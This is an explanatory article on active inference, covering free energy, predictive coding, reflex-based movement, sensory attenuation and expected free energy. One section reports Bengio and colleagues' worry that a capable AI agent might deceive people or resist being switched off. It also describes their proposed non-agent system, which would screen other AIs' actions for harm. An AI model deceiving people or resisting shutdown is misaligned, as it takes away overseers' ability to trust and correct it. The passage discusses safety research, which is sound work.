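# Active inference and the claim that perception and action cannot be separated

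## What does active inference claim about perceiving and acting?

Active inference is a theory of how living things perceive, learn and act. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, of University College London, and his collaborators developed it from about 2006, and other researchers have since applied it in psychiatry, robotics and the philosophy of mind. According to the theory, an organism has a model of how its sensations arise, and it perceives and acts to keep the model and its sensations in agreement. When the two disagree, the organism can revise its estimate of what is going on, which is perception, or change what is going on, which is action.

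Some of the researchers who developed active inference go further and conclude that perceiving and acting are inseparable. If that were true of minds in general, anything that understood the world well would also have to act in it.

### The basic terms

Someone turning on a shower can feel the water but cannot see the hot-water tank in the cellar. The state of the tank is a hidden cause, and the temperature on her skin is an observation. Her *generative model* is a joint probability distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of tank state and water temperature. It is the product of a *prior* and a *likelihood*. The prior is the probability of each state of the tank before she feels the water, say 90 per cent hot and 10 per cent cold. The likelihood is the probability of each sensation given each state of the tank. Suppose a cold tank always gives cold water, and a hot tank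 gives cold water one time in ten because water has been standing in the pipe.

The water comes out cold. The *prediction error* is the gap between the temperature she predicted and the one she feels, perhaps twenty degrees. *Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observation. Cold water had a probability of 19 per cent (9 from a hot tank with standing water, 10 from a cold tank), so its surprisal is about 1.7. Warm water would have had a surprisal of about 0.2. In this field, "surprise" nearly always means surprisal, not a feeling. Bayes' rule then turns her prior into a *posterior*, the probability of each state given what she felt. She had been confident of a hot shower, but the chance that the tank is cold is now 10 in 19, just over half.

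So far she has only changed what she believes. But she can also turn the tap further towards hot, which may remove the error by warming the water.

In *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024) use survival to explain why an organism would keep surprisal low. A living thing has to stay within a small range of states, and being out of water is a very improbable state for a fish. Calculating surprisal means summing over every hidden cause that could have produced the observation. A tank has only two states, but the world outside a fish has too many for this to be practical. The theory therefore replaces surprisal with *variational free energy*, which is never lower than surprisal and which an organism could compute from its sensations and current beliefs.

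### From Helmholtz to Friston

The idea that perceiving is a kind of inferring goes back to the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. In the 1860s he argued that what people see is a conclusion they reach unconsciously and cannot reason away. For example, the sun appears to sink behind a fixed horizon even to people who know that the horizon is moving. Many psychologists thought "unconscious inference" was a contradiction in terms because they took inference to be a conscious act, and the idea had little influence for a long time.

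The theory's account of action has different origins from its account of perception. Pezzulo and colleagues trace it to William James's ideomotor psychology, in which people select actions by their anticipated effects, and to the cybernetics of Norbert Wiener and his successors, in which a goal-directed system compares a desired state with the sensed one and acts to reduce the difference. These traditions had rather little to do with Helmholtz, and people had studied perception and action separately for about a century. Pezzulo and colleagues count uniting the two under one quantity among the key innovations of active inference.

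Free energy entered theories of perception through machine learning. A thermodynamic form of free energy is named after Helmholtz, but he never connected it with his work on perception. According to the history in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton, Radford Neal and Richard Zemel first made the connection in 1995, in a neural network they named the Helmholtz machine. It learned to infer the probable causes of the patterns it received, without labels.

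Four years later Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard turned the idea into a model that neuroscientists could compare with brain recordings. In their *predictive coding* network, each level predicts the activity of the level below and receives back only the part it failed to predict. They trained three levels of the network on patches from five photographs of natural scenes. It then reproduced a long-puzzling effect in the visual cortex, where some cells respond strongly to a short bar but weakly or not at all when the same bar extends beyond their patch of the visual field. Rao and Ballard proposed that these cells signal prediction errors. In natural scenes a short stretch of edge usually belongs to a longer one, so the higher level predicts the long bar well and little error remains. Of the 32 error units they examined, 28 showed the effect, and all but 5 of those lost it when feedback from the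 higher level was removed.

The Helmholtz machine and Rao and Ballard's network infer what could have caused the images they are given, but they cannot act to change those images. Friston's contribution was to ask what happens when such a system can also influence its input. In 2006, he, James Kilner and Lee Harrison proposed that an organism can lower free energy either by changing its beliefs or by changing how it samples its surroundings.

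Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, then demonstrated the proposal in simulations. One agent had a generative model in which it moved along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path that never repeats itself. In its actual environment, every state decayed to zero if left alone. The agent's expectations about its own motion had an extremely high *precision* (the inverse variance of a signal or prior, which sets how much weight it gets in an update). Their standard deviation was 0.00034, which left the agent almost no room to remove prediction error by revising its beliefs. Instead, it removed the error by moving itself along the looping path, and it compensated when an outside force pushed it off course. With action switched off, the same agent wandered around its resting point as outside forces pushed it. In the same paper, an agent solves the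 mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a car must find its way up a hill, without any notion of reward.

By 2010 Friston was presenting free energy as a candidate for a unified theory of the brain, and he and his colleagues had extended the idea to ordinary movement. On this account, the brain predicts how the arm would feel in its new position, and the reflexes move the arm until the prediction comes true. The brain sends the muscles no commands in the usual sense. Pezzulo and colleagues describe the step from predictive coding to active inference as adding simple motor reflexes to a perceptual network.

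### Predictive processing, the free energy principle and active inference

Writers often use these three names as if they were interchangeable.

*Predictive processing* is the family of theories in which the brain predicts its sensory input and uses prediction error to correct itself. Predictive coding, its best-known member, is a hypothesis about brains, so recordings from neurons can count for or against it. It does not require the brain to produce any movement.

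The *free energy principle* is the far more general claim that any system with a lasting boundary can be described as minimising variational free energy. Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025), in *Five Fristonian Formulae*, extend it to organelles, cells, organs, organisms and societies. Friston said in a 2018 interview that nobody could falsify the principle, just as nobody could falsify Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics. One can only ask whether a given system conforms to it.

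*Active inference* describes perception, action and planning as the minimisation of free energy. Parr and colleagues treat it as a direct corollary of the free energy principle, with a second quantity, *expected free energy*, added for planning. Planning needs this quantity because variational free energy depends on observations the organism already has, so it cannot rank possible futures. Expected free energy scores a course of action by how undesirable its outcomes are expected to be, minus how much information they are expected to provide.

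Keeping the names apart matters because evidence for one idea is not automatically evidence for the others. The bar-detecting cells are evidence, of a sort, for predictive coding, but they have no bearing on whether a perceiver must act. The free energy principle is also only loosely linked to Helmholtz's account of perception. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, argue that the two are "conceptually independent" because one can apply the principle to an organism by describing how its dynamics couple to its surroundings, without mentioning hypotheses or inference. So a person could accept the principle and reject the account of perception that usually accompanies it, or the reverse.

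### Three readings of the claim

Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) make the strongest form of the claim in *A tale of two densities*. They hold that active inference implies that "perception is a form of action", and that the two "cannot be pulled apart as they sometimes are in the Bayesian brain framework". On the Bayesian brain view, brains hold probabilistic beliefs and update them by something like Bayes' rule. Ramstead and colleagues treat what advocates of that view call perceptual inference as only one moment in the selection of a policy, which is a sequence of actions. Their position rests on the view that the generative model is a system for controlling behaviour and not a picture of the world.

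In the source's own wording, a neighbouring framework does sometimes separate perception and action, so the claim that they cannot be separated can hardly mean that the separation makes no sense. The claim could mean at least three other things: that separating them is a mistake about organisms, that the mathematics of active inference has no natural place for the separation, or something about every possible mind.

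The mildest is the *same-quantity* reading, on which perception and action minimise the same thing. *Active inference and learning* (2016) makes almost exactly this claim, that action, perception and learning "all minimise the same quantity", namely variational free energy. Even this needs a qualification, since the choice between plans depends on expected free energy, which is a different function. And a shared target does not by itself make two activities one. Insulating the loft and turning down the thermostat, for example, are different activities even though both lower a household's heating bill.

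A bolder claim, the *no-division* reading, is that no working system can be divided into a part that perceives and a part that acts. The best support for it is that perception and action form a loop. Ramstead and colleagues point out that the causes of an organism's sensations depend on its actions, while its actions depend on what it infers. That is true, but loops can have separable parts. For example, the thermometer in a thermostat and the boiler that the thermostat controls form a loop, yet either can be replaced without the other.

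Active inference models differ in how easily perception and action can be separated. In the 2009 simulations, the generative model did not represent action. It produced predictions, and a separate equation moved the agent to fulfil them. The experimenters could switch that equation off and run everything else. In the later models that Ramstead and colleagues have in mind, policies are variables inside the generative model, next to the hidden states, and the agent infers both together. It is much less obvious where one would divide perception from action in these models. The view that the two cannot be separated has become more plausible as the theory has changed, which suggests that it depends a good deal on which model one uses.

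On the *no-spectator* reading, nothing perceives or models a world unless it acts. This claim applies to everything, including organisms and machines, so a single counterexample would refute it.

The claim that perception and action cannot be divided into separate parts and the claim that nothing can perceive without acting are independent. Perceiving and acting might be entangled in every animal brain, even though an engineer could build a system that only perceives. Alternatively, every perceiver might have to act, but do so with a distinct part that could be detached.

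### The weather forecaster

A weather forecaster is a good test of how widely the same-quantity reading applies. She has a generative model of the atmosphere and uses pressure readings and satellite images to update her beliefs about fronts and moisture that she cannot observe directly. One common score for her forecasts is her surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the weather that occurred. If she gave rain a 30 per cent chance and it rains, she scores 1.2. If she had given it 80 per cent, she would have scored 0.2.

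Suppose the forecaster now has an aircraft that can reliably seed clouds. She has forecast rain, but the sky looks likely to stay dry, so she sends up the plane. Her surprisal falls, just as it would have with a better forecast. Belief and intervention lower the same quantity, as the same-quantity reading claims. If the aircraft is then grounded, she can no longer change the weather, but she understands it as well as she did before. This is consistent with the same-quantity reading, since acting would still have lowered her surprisal, but it makes the no-spectator reading look false.

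The forecaster's perception may depend on action, since she moves her eyes, decides which station to check and once had to learn what rain is by standing in it. A program that receives a fixed stream of readings and computes the probability of rain does none of these things. Friston and colleagues wrote in 2009 that they use "perception" to mean inferring the causes of sensory input, not merely measuring it. By that definition, which doesn't mention acting, the program perceives and a barometer does not. Many philosophers would require more of perception, but this is the theory's own definition.

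A defender of the no-spectator reading still has some good replies. Publishing a forecast may already be an action. The program may depend on the actions of the people who chose where to put the weather stations. Or a model that has only observed may turn out worse, in some way that matters, than one that has acted and observed the results. The first reply depends on how action is defined, and the last needs to be tested by experiment. But none of them follows from the fact that perception and action lower the same quantity, which is the part of the theory its proponents most clearly agree on.

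### Why it matters which reading is right

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a kind of AI system they call a scientist AI. They worry that a very capable agent, meaning a system that selects its outputs for their expected effects on the world, might deceive people or resist being switched off if its goals were slightly wrong. They would build a system whose only job is to explain what it observes. One component generates theories that could account for the data. Another answers questions by computing probabilities from those theories, and it tracks how uncertain they are. The system's answers are not meant to advance any goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues want to use it to speed up research and to guard against harm from other AI systems. It would estimate the chance that an action proposed by another system does harm, and the action would not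 go ahead if that chance were too high. The plan assumes that a system can model the world well without being an agent.

The same-quantity reading gives no reason to doubt that assumption. The no-spectator reading, if true, would defeat the plan, because the system would either fail to model the world or in fact be acting in it. The no-division reading would be a problem for anyone who hoped to train an agent first and then extract its world model for safe use, but it would still allow the approach that Bengio and colleagues prefer, which is to build the modeler without the agent from the start.

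## How can one quantity drive both perception and movement?

The claim that perception and action lower the same quantity, variational free energy, is mathematical. Breaking that quantity into its terms shows in what sense the claim is true and how much follows from it.

### Splitting free energy in two

Let *x* stand for a hidden cause, such as the state of the hot-water tank, and *y* for an observation, such as the temperature of the water. The generative model is then p(x, y). The organism also holds a belief q(x), which gives a probability to each cause and may not yet be the right one. Variational free energy, F, is the average over that belief of

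ln q(x) − ln p(x, y).

By the rules of probability, p(x, y) is the posterior p(x | y) multiplied by p(y), the overall probability of the observation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Since ln p(y) is the same for every cause, averaging leaves it unchanged, and the result is

F = D[q(x) ‖ p(x | y)] − ln p(y).

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief is from the posterior given by Bayes' rule. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The second term is surprisal, so free energy is never less than surprisal and equals it when the belief matches the posterior.

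When the cold water reaches the woman in the shower, she still gives the tank a 90 per cent chance of being hot. Her free energy is 2.07, the sum of 1.66 of surprisal and 0.41 of divergence. She can remove the divergence by updating her belief to the posterior, on which the tank is slightly more likely to be cold than hot. Further changes in belief can't lower her free energy, because the surprisal depends on how improbable her model makes cold water, whatever she now believes about the tank. To lower the surprisal, she has to change the water. If she turns the tap and the water runs warm, surprisal drops to 0.2, and so does free energy once her belief about the tank has caught up.

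Changing the water also changes which belief is correct, so action usually moves both terms. Another way of splitting free energy isolates the effect of action better. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, write it as complexity minus accuracy:

F = D[q(x) ‖ p(x)] − average of ln p(y | x).

Complexity is the distance between the belief and the prior. Accuracy is the average log probability of the observation under the belief. The observation *y* appears only in the accuracy term, so action can only bring about sensations that fit what the organism already believes.

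An organism that cannot compute surprisal could still compute free energy if its belief about the world has a simple shape. The usual argument for free energy leaves out this condition, but McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015) point out in *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* that the argument does not hold in general, because computing free energy still requires averaging over every possible state of the world. Most models of movement assume the belief is a bell curve, so the organism only has to track a best guess. Free energy then reduces, apart from constants, to a sum of squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its precision.

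### A body that expects to be at 37 degrees

Suppose a body's model gives it an expected temperature of 37 degrees, and its sensors read 35. Let *y* be the sensed temperature and *m* the body's belief about its temperature. Let *s* be the precision of the sensors and *k* the precision of the expectation. Leaving out constants,

F = ½ [s (y − m)² + k (m − 37)²].

The first error is the gap between sensation and belief, and the second is the gap between belief and expectation. With both precisions set to 1, free energy is 2 whether the belief about body temperature stays at 37 degrees or moves to the reading of 35. It is lowest at a belief of 36, where it equals 1. This minimum is the surprisal, and any free energy above it is divergence.

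In active inference, both belief and action move downhill on F. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, write out the two rules for a general linear system. For a single steady temperature they come to

change in m = s (y − m) + k (37 − m)

change in a = (dy/da) × s (m − y).

Here *a* is the amount of shivering, and dy/da is the change in sensed temperature that a little more shivering produces. For simplicity, dy/da can be 1. With both precisions at 1, the belief settles at 36 degrees, where the sensors and the expectation pull on it equally. The second rule then gives a push of 1 towards more shivering. When the body has warmed to 36 degrees, the belief is 36.5 and the push is 0.5. At 37 degrees both errors are zero, and shivering stays at whatever level keeps the body there.

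Without the factor dy/da, the body would have an error to correct but no way to determine whether to shiver or sweat. If the factor had the wrong sign, a cold body would cool itself further. Free energy does not provide this factor, since F contains only sensations, beliefs and expectations. Baltieri and Buckley set it to 1 for every sensation in their model. McGregor and colleagues object to treating the link between bodily sensations and motor signals as given, because animals have to learn what their movements do. They propose that the agent choose actions using its model of how each one affects all its senses. They tried this on a simulated creature with a one-bit sensor and a one-bit motor, which had to find its preferred spot in a ring-shaped world by following a chemical.

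How hard the body tries depends on how firmly it holds its expectation. With the sensors' precision still at 1 and the reading still 35, the equations give:

| Precision of the expectation | Belief settles at | Free energy | Push to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 36 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 36.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

(Free energy and the push are equal here only because the gap happens to be two degrees.)

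As the precision of the expectation shrinks towards zero, the push to move fades. At zero, the body's estimate relies entirely on its sensors, so no error remains and the body does nothing. Passive inference is therefore a limiting case of the same equations.

The push is also zero when dy/da is 0, as in a paralysed body that cannot warm itself. Its belief settles at 36 and its free energy stays at 1, because it has a firm expectation that it cannot fulfil. The weather forecaster whose aircraft is grounded is in the same position. She still uses her good prior knowledge of the climate. Under the equations, she can be passive without giving up that knowledge.

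Where action is possible, though, the table implies that the body acts only to the extent that its belief about its temperature remains different from its sensor readings. Baltieri and Buckley accept this odd consequence and describe inaccurate perception as a prerequisite for acting. An agent that estimated its observations accurately would have no errors for action to remove, and would become "a simple mirror of its world".

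In one demonstration, a simulated block slides without friction and has to stop at a given position. Its generative model contains a spring that pulls it to the target and a damper that slows it down, neither of which exists outside the model. In five runs from random starting positions and speeds, the block's estimates of its position and speed were very inaccurate, yet it reached the target every time.

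Baltieri and Buckley also note that action in this scheme responds to the raw observation, whereas standard control designs respond to an estimate of the hidden state. If the body is at 37 degrees but its sensors read two degrees low, it will shiver until they read 37, by which time its true temperature is 39. Any thermostat with a faulty sensor produces the same error. Strictly, then, action makes the sensor readings fit the model, although people sometimes describe it as making the world fit.

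### From prediction to muscle

Active inference explains limb movement through spinal reflexes. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) sets out the proposal in detail. In this account, the motor cortex predicts how a rising arm would feel and sends the prediction to the spinal cord. The spinal cord compares it with proprioceptive signals, which come from receptors in the muscles, tendons and joints and carry information about the body's position and effort. The difference excites motor neurons, and the muscle contracts until the signals match the prediction.

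The knee-jerk test uses the same kind of circuit. The doctor's hammer stretches the tendon, which changes the sensation but not the prediction, and the leg kicks. In a voluntary movement, the prediction changes first. *Reflections on agranular architecture* suggests calling the descending signals "intentions" rather than "commands", because they leave the reflexes to determine the muscle forces.

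The reflex also provides a dy/da, since its wiring already links a muscle's stretching to its contraction. For arms and legs, this partly answers McGregor and colleagues. But they also ask what the equivalent would be in a bacterium or a swarm of bees, which behave adaptively without a spinal cord.

Adams and colleagues argue that the descending signals are predictions. They reason that a command to a muscle should not depend on what the rest of the arm is doing, whereas a prediction of how a movement will feel should depend on where the arm starts. They cite experiments in which Michael Graziano stimulated the motor cortex of monkeys. Stimulating the same point activated the biceps or the triceps depending on how far the arm was bent, and half a second of stimulation sent the arm to a particular location wherever it had started. Other researchers have criticised the method because no natural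 brain activity resembles half a second of steady current.

Adams and colleagues' main evidence that the motor cortex sends predictions is anatomical. In the visual cortex, descending connections are diffuse and tend to modulate their targets, while ascending connections are more focused and tend to drive them. In predictive coding, predictions travel down the hierarchy and errors travel up. If the motor cortex sends predictions too, its outgoing connections should resemble the descending visual ones. Adams and colleagues found that they mostly do. For example, a single fibre from the cortex to the spinal cord reaches many motor neurons that control different muscle groups. The one exception is that descending visual connections start mainly in the lower layers of the cortex, while descending motor connections start more in the upper layers.

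This is decent evidence against the view that the motor cortex controls muscles individually, but much weaker evidence that it sends predictions instead. An older theory, threshold control, also holds that the brain sets the conditions under which reflexes fire, but it doesn't treat those settings as predictions. *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* describes the descending prediction as a "set point" for the reflex, the same term used for a thermostat's target temperature.

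### Why a mover has to discount its senses

The proposal so far doesn't explain how the prediction lasts long enough to cause movement. Before the arm moves, its receptors signal that it is still. These signals reach the brain as well as the reflex, and they should correct the brain's belief that the arm is rising. The prediction would then disappear before the reflex had moved the arm.

Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, propose that the brain solves this by temporarily lowering the precision of sensory errors during movement, which they call sensory attenuation. In their simulation, a subject has a prior belief that it will briefly produce a force. With strong attenuation (a setting of 6), the belief persists and the subject produces the force. As they reduced attenuation towards −4, movement faded away. This overall trend is clear,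 but they describe a setting of 2 inconsistently, in one place as giving about half the maximum movement and in another as a failure to move.

In the temperature example, the sensors' precision appears in both rules, so lowering it protects the belief but also weakens the push. If the precision of the sensors drops to 0.25 and that of the expectation stays at 1, the belief rises from 36 to 36.6, while the push falls from 1 to 0.4. Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, distinguishes errors that travel up to the brain from errors that drive the reflex, and holds that movement requires attenuating only the first kind. If only the upward errors have a precision of 0.25, the belief is still 36.6 but the push is 1.6. Belief and action then no longer minimize exactly the same function. However, Brown and colleagues' equations use one weighted error for both, and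 their simulated subject still moves, so the split may not be strictly necessary.

### The force-matching illusion

Attenuation would explain why a force apparently feels weaker to people when they produce it themselves. In 2003, Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues applied a force to people's fingers and asked them to reproduce it. People pressed too hard when they used another finger directly, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control a robot that did the pressing.

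Brown and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulation. They assumed that people report the strength of a sensation as the lower end of their 90 per cent confidence interval, rather than their best estimate. Suppose someone's best estimate of a force is 2 units, whether she or a robot is pressing. If the lower end is 1.8 for the robot's press but 1.4 for her own, which she senses less precisely, her own press will seem weaker and she will press harder to compensate. When they varied the simulated forces from half to twice the normal size, the self-produced force was always too large, as it is in people. The match to human data is impressive, but it depends heavily on the assumption about confidence intervals. They acknowledge that few experiments have directly tested whether uncertainty makes a sensation feel weaker.

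An older explanation of why self-produced touch feels weak is that the brain predicts the touch from a copy of its motor command, and well-predicted touches feel weaker. Brown and colleagues list several findings that fit this explanation poorly. During movement, people are also less sensitive to touches applied by an experimenter, which their own commands could not predict. The loss of sensitivity can begin up to 400 milliseconds before the movement does. In one study of self-produced tones, attenuation was the same whether or not people could predict the tone.

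Experiments on tickling are harder to interpret. In 1999, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues had people tickle themselves through a robot, and found that it tickled more when the robot delayed or altered the movement, as the older explanation predicts. In 2015, George Van Doorn and colleagues found that altering the movements without people noticing did not make the touch tickle more. When told about the alterations and asked to watch for them, people found their own touch and someone else's equally ticklish. Wiese takes this to show that attention matters more than predictability, since active inference identifies attention with the setting of precision. But to explain the 1999 result, he must also assume that people treated the robot as a separate cause of the touch, which he grants may need more testing.

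The evidence suggests that attenuation does more than cancel predictable touch, but it does not show that attenuation allows a movement to start. A brain that dampened sensation during movement for some other reason, such as to avoid being flooded with useless signals, would produce much the same results.

The work on schizophrenia bears more directly on the mechanism. People with schizophrenia show less of the force-matching illusion, so they match forces more accurately. Brown and colleagues simulated this by reducing attenuation. To get the simulated subject to move, they then had to raise the precision of its higher-level beliefs by four logarithmic units, or about 55 times. It now judged forces accurately, but when it pressed a finger against its hand, it also inferred that an outside force was pushing the hand back. This resembles the delusion, common in schizophrenia, that an outside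 force is interfering with one's actions. A simulation can show that the mechanism would produce such symptoms, but not that it does so in people with schizophrenia.

### Is the mover mistaken?

Wiese concludes that, if active inference is right, action depends on the brain systematically misrepresenting the precision of sensory signals. Just before an arm moves, the brain treats the signals from it as noisier than before, although they are not. Wiese leaves open whether the belief "my arm is moving" is also a misrepresentation. It may be more like a desire, which is not mistaken just because it is unfulfilled.

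He also argues that the error is useful in itself. On this theory, correcting the brain's estimate of precision would prevent movement, unless the brain compensated in the way that gave Brown and colleagues' subject its delusion. By contrast, a car's rear-view mirror makes other cars look further away than they are, but this distortion is only a side effect of the curve that widens the view, and drivers would be better off without the distortion.

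Wiese argues that sensation is never simply off, because people in the force-matching task still feel their own finger, only less strongly. This is a response to the possible objection that the estimate is merely a switch that turns sensation off, and so cannot be false.

This reply does not settle the matter, because a dimmer switch also works by degrees but represents nothing. The answer depends on whether the brain uses the quantity as an estimate of noise at other times, as it does according to the theory.

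### What a shared quantity leaves open

Adams and colleagues infer from the free energy principle that the perceptual and motor systems "should not be regarded as separate". A shared objective alone cannot support that conclusion. Insulating the loft and turning down the thermostat both lower the heating bill, but they are separate activities. Free energy does connect belief and action more closely than that, because the term s (y − m)² contains both the sensation and the belief. Even so, each rule can run without the other. If the body cannot act, the first rule still estimates its temperature. If the belief is stuck at 37, the second rule still gives a push of 2 when the sensors read 35, so the body works like a thermostat, without estimating its temperature.

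A better argument for inseparability is that a single belief serves as both estimate and target. Suppose a fever raises the expected temperature to 39, with both precisions at 1 and the sensors still reading 35. The push to shiver doubles from 1 to 2, as it should in a fever. But the body's belief about its present temperature also rises, from 36 to 37, although that temperature hasn't changed. In such a system, no one could change the goal without also changing perception.

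McGregor and colleagues show that the mathematics does not require such a system. A designer can use the free energy function once to find the belief that best explains the observations, and again, with a desired state in place of the belief, to find the best action. With a flat prior for the estimate and a target of 37 degrees, the body correctly estimates its temperature at 35 degrees, and its push to act is 2, stronger than that of any body in the table. So the rule that an accurate perceiver has no reason to move holds only for systems that store their goals inside their estimates.

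McGregor and colleagues say that keeping belief and desire separate takes little extra computation, though they accept that a single state may be more biologically plausible, since an animal has only one brain. The two designs also have different implications for fever. People usually feel cold as a fever starts, which is awkward for a theory in which the new target raises their estimate of their body temperature. A defender could reply that the feeling of cold reflects the increased prediction error rather than the belief.

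## Where do goals and curiosity come from?

Shivering corrects an error the body already senses, but someone who packs a coat in the morning is preparing for cold she has not felt yet. Active inference uses a quantity called expected free energy to account for choices like this. Its accounts of goals and curiosity both depend on this quantity, and critics dispute whether it follows from the rest of the theory.

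### Scoring a plan

For each policy π, or sequence of actions, the agent predicts the hidden states *x* and the observations *y* that would follow. It also has a *prior preference*, written p̃(y), which is a goal in the form of a probability distribution: the agent gives high probability to the outcomes it wants. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write expected free energy, G, as the average over the predicted states and observations of

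ln q(x | π) − ln p̃(x, y).

Here q(x | π) is the agent's belief about where the policy leads, before it sees the result. The other distribution, p̃(x, y), is a copy of the generative model biased towards the preferred outcomes. It is p̃(y) multiplied by q(x | y), the belief the agent would hold after observing *y*. Substituting this gives

G(π) = average of −ln p̃(y), minus average of D[q(x | y) ‖ q(x | π)].

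The first term is the expected cost, which is the surprisal of the outcomes under the agent's preferences. The second is the expected information gain, or how much the observations would change the agent's beliefs. Lower scores are better.

In a simple example, a prize is equally likely to be in the left or right arm of a maze. The agent can enter an arm, read a cue about the prize's location, or stay where it is. Its preferences are expressed as probabilities of 55 per cent for having the prize, 35 per cent for having no result yet and 10 per cent for being in an empty arm. Taking the negative logarithms gives penalties of 0.60, 1.05 and 2.30. The agent has no preference about what the cue shows.

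With two equally likely locations, the agent's uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). A perfect cue removes all of it. A cue that is right 80 per cent of the time leaves the agent 80 per cent sure, with 0.50 nats of uncertainty, so it removes only 0.19 nats.

| Next move | Expected cost | Expected information gain | Expected free energy |
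|---|---|---|---|
| Read a perfect cue | 1.05 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Enter an arm | 1.45 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Read an 80 per cent cue | 1.05 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Stay put | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |

The agent reads the perfect cue if there is one. If it has only the unreliable cue, it gambles on an arm, since entering an arm also reveals where the prize is. After a perfect cue, the agent has nothing left to learn, so curiosity no longer affects its choice and it goes to the prize, at a cost of 0.60.

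Without the information column, a perfect cue would score no better than staying put, partly because the table covers only one move. Scoring more moves doesn't help if each policy is a fixed list of actions, because "read the cue, then go left" ends in an empty arm half the time, however good the cue is. A planner that could score "read the cue, then follow it" would have a reason to read the cue without any curiosity, because the expected cost of entering an arm would fall from 1.45 to 0.60. Decision theorists usually value information by how much it improves later choices. In expected free energy, information counts for its own sake, so if the agent's model included a coin in a closed box, looking at the coin would also be worth 0.69 nats, even if nothing depended on it.

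Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, compared planners with and without the information term. In 200 runs of a maze like this one, those with the term always read the cue and found the prize. Two versions without it never read the cue and found the prize in 48 and 52 per cent of runs. But these two could not make a later move depend on what the cue had shown, so their failure does not prove that curiosity is the only good reason to look.

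A second maze had unreliable movements and a safe exit worth a third of the prize. Agents using the standard method, which scores fixed lists of actions, read the cue in only 66 per cent of runs, even with the information term. Agents using Nuijten and colleagues' method, which lets later actions depend on the state the agent reaches, read it in every run.

### An agent with no goals

If the agent's preferences are flat, every outcome in the maze has the same penalty of 1.10, so the agent ranks its moves only by how much information they provide. The perfect cue and the two arms tie for first, the unreliable cue comes next, and staying put is last. Once the agent knows where the prize is, it has no reason to fetch it.

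*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes expected free energy as information gain with costs or constraints added. An agent without those costs or constraints would choose its actions only to gain information. The paper connects expected free energy with optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that studies how to choose the most informative experiment.

An experimenter still selects its outputs for their expected effects, even if the only effects it values are those on its own beliefs. Some experiments also have large effects on the world. A chemist who only wants to know whether a mixture is explosive may destroy the laboratory by testing it. To turn an agent into a spectator, one therefore has to take away its choice of actions as well as its goals. A program that receives a fixed stream of weather readings, for example, has no policies to rank by expected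 free energy.

### Does curiosity follow from free energy?

Friston and his colleagues originally justified expected free energy with an argument from consistency. An organism that minimises free energy must expect to choose policies that keep minimising it. Otherwise it would choose some that don't, and so would not be a minimiser. It can't know its future observations, so it has to minimise the free energy it expects.

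Millidge and colleagues object that this argument leads to a different quantity. They take variational free energy and average it over the observations that the agent predicts, which gives the average of

ln q(x | y) − ln p̃(x, y).

Millidge and colleagues call this the free energy of the future. It differs from expected free energy only in its first term, which uses the belief after the observation, as in variational free energy, rather than the belief before it. All the curiosity in expected free energy comes from this difference, because expected free energy equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain. They conclude that the exploratory term is "present by construction".

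In the two-arm maze, their quantity equals the expected cost alone, so a perfect cue and staying put both score 1.05. They also split it into a reward for accuracy and a penalty on information gain, and infer that an agent minimising it would explore as little as possible. In both cases, extending free energy into the future does not produce curiosity.

Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, so minimising it limits how large surprisal can be. Expected free energy is normally lower than the expected surprisal, so minimising it does not keep the expected surprisal small. For the perfect cue, expected free energy is 0.36 and the expected surprisal is 1.05.

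Expected free energy may still be a good objective, as Millidge and colleagues acknowledge, because curiosity is often useful. They dispute the claim that the free energy principle requires curiosity.

In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) found a related difficulty when they tried to derive four published formulas for expected free energy from a single definition. One definition yields all four, but nobody has justified it, and it rules out many preferences an agent might have. Another has a justification but yields only two.

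### Planning as inference

One defence is that expected free energy is rooted in the physics of the free energy principle and never really rested on the argument from consistency. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) grants that the first motivation was intuitive, but says that theorists derive expected free energy from this physics for physical particles.

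Several works from 2025 and 2026 keep variational free energy as the only objective and change the model instead. Nuijten and colleagues multiply the generative model by the agent's preferences and by three other factors, which they call *epistemic priors*. These raise the probability of plans that keep many future states open, of states that produce clear observations, and of observations from which the agent can learn about unknown features of its surroundings. Minimising ordinary variational free energy on the enlarged model yields expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs. An earlier paper with the same title as theirs, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), concludes that planning and inference no longer need to be separate operations.

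The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't really answer Millidge and colleagues, because someone still has to add curiosity, either to the objective or to the model. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the epistemic priors to yield expected free energy. The priors are also strange as beliefs, because they depend on conclusions the agent is still trying to reach, so it has to solve for both together. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, then proved that using these priors is exactly equivalent to leaving the model unchanged and adding entropy terms to the objective. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) likewise classifies active inference as one of several methods that differ in the entropy terms they add.

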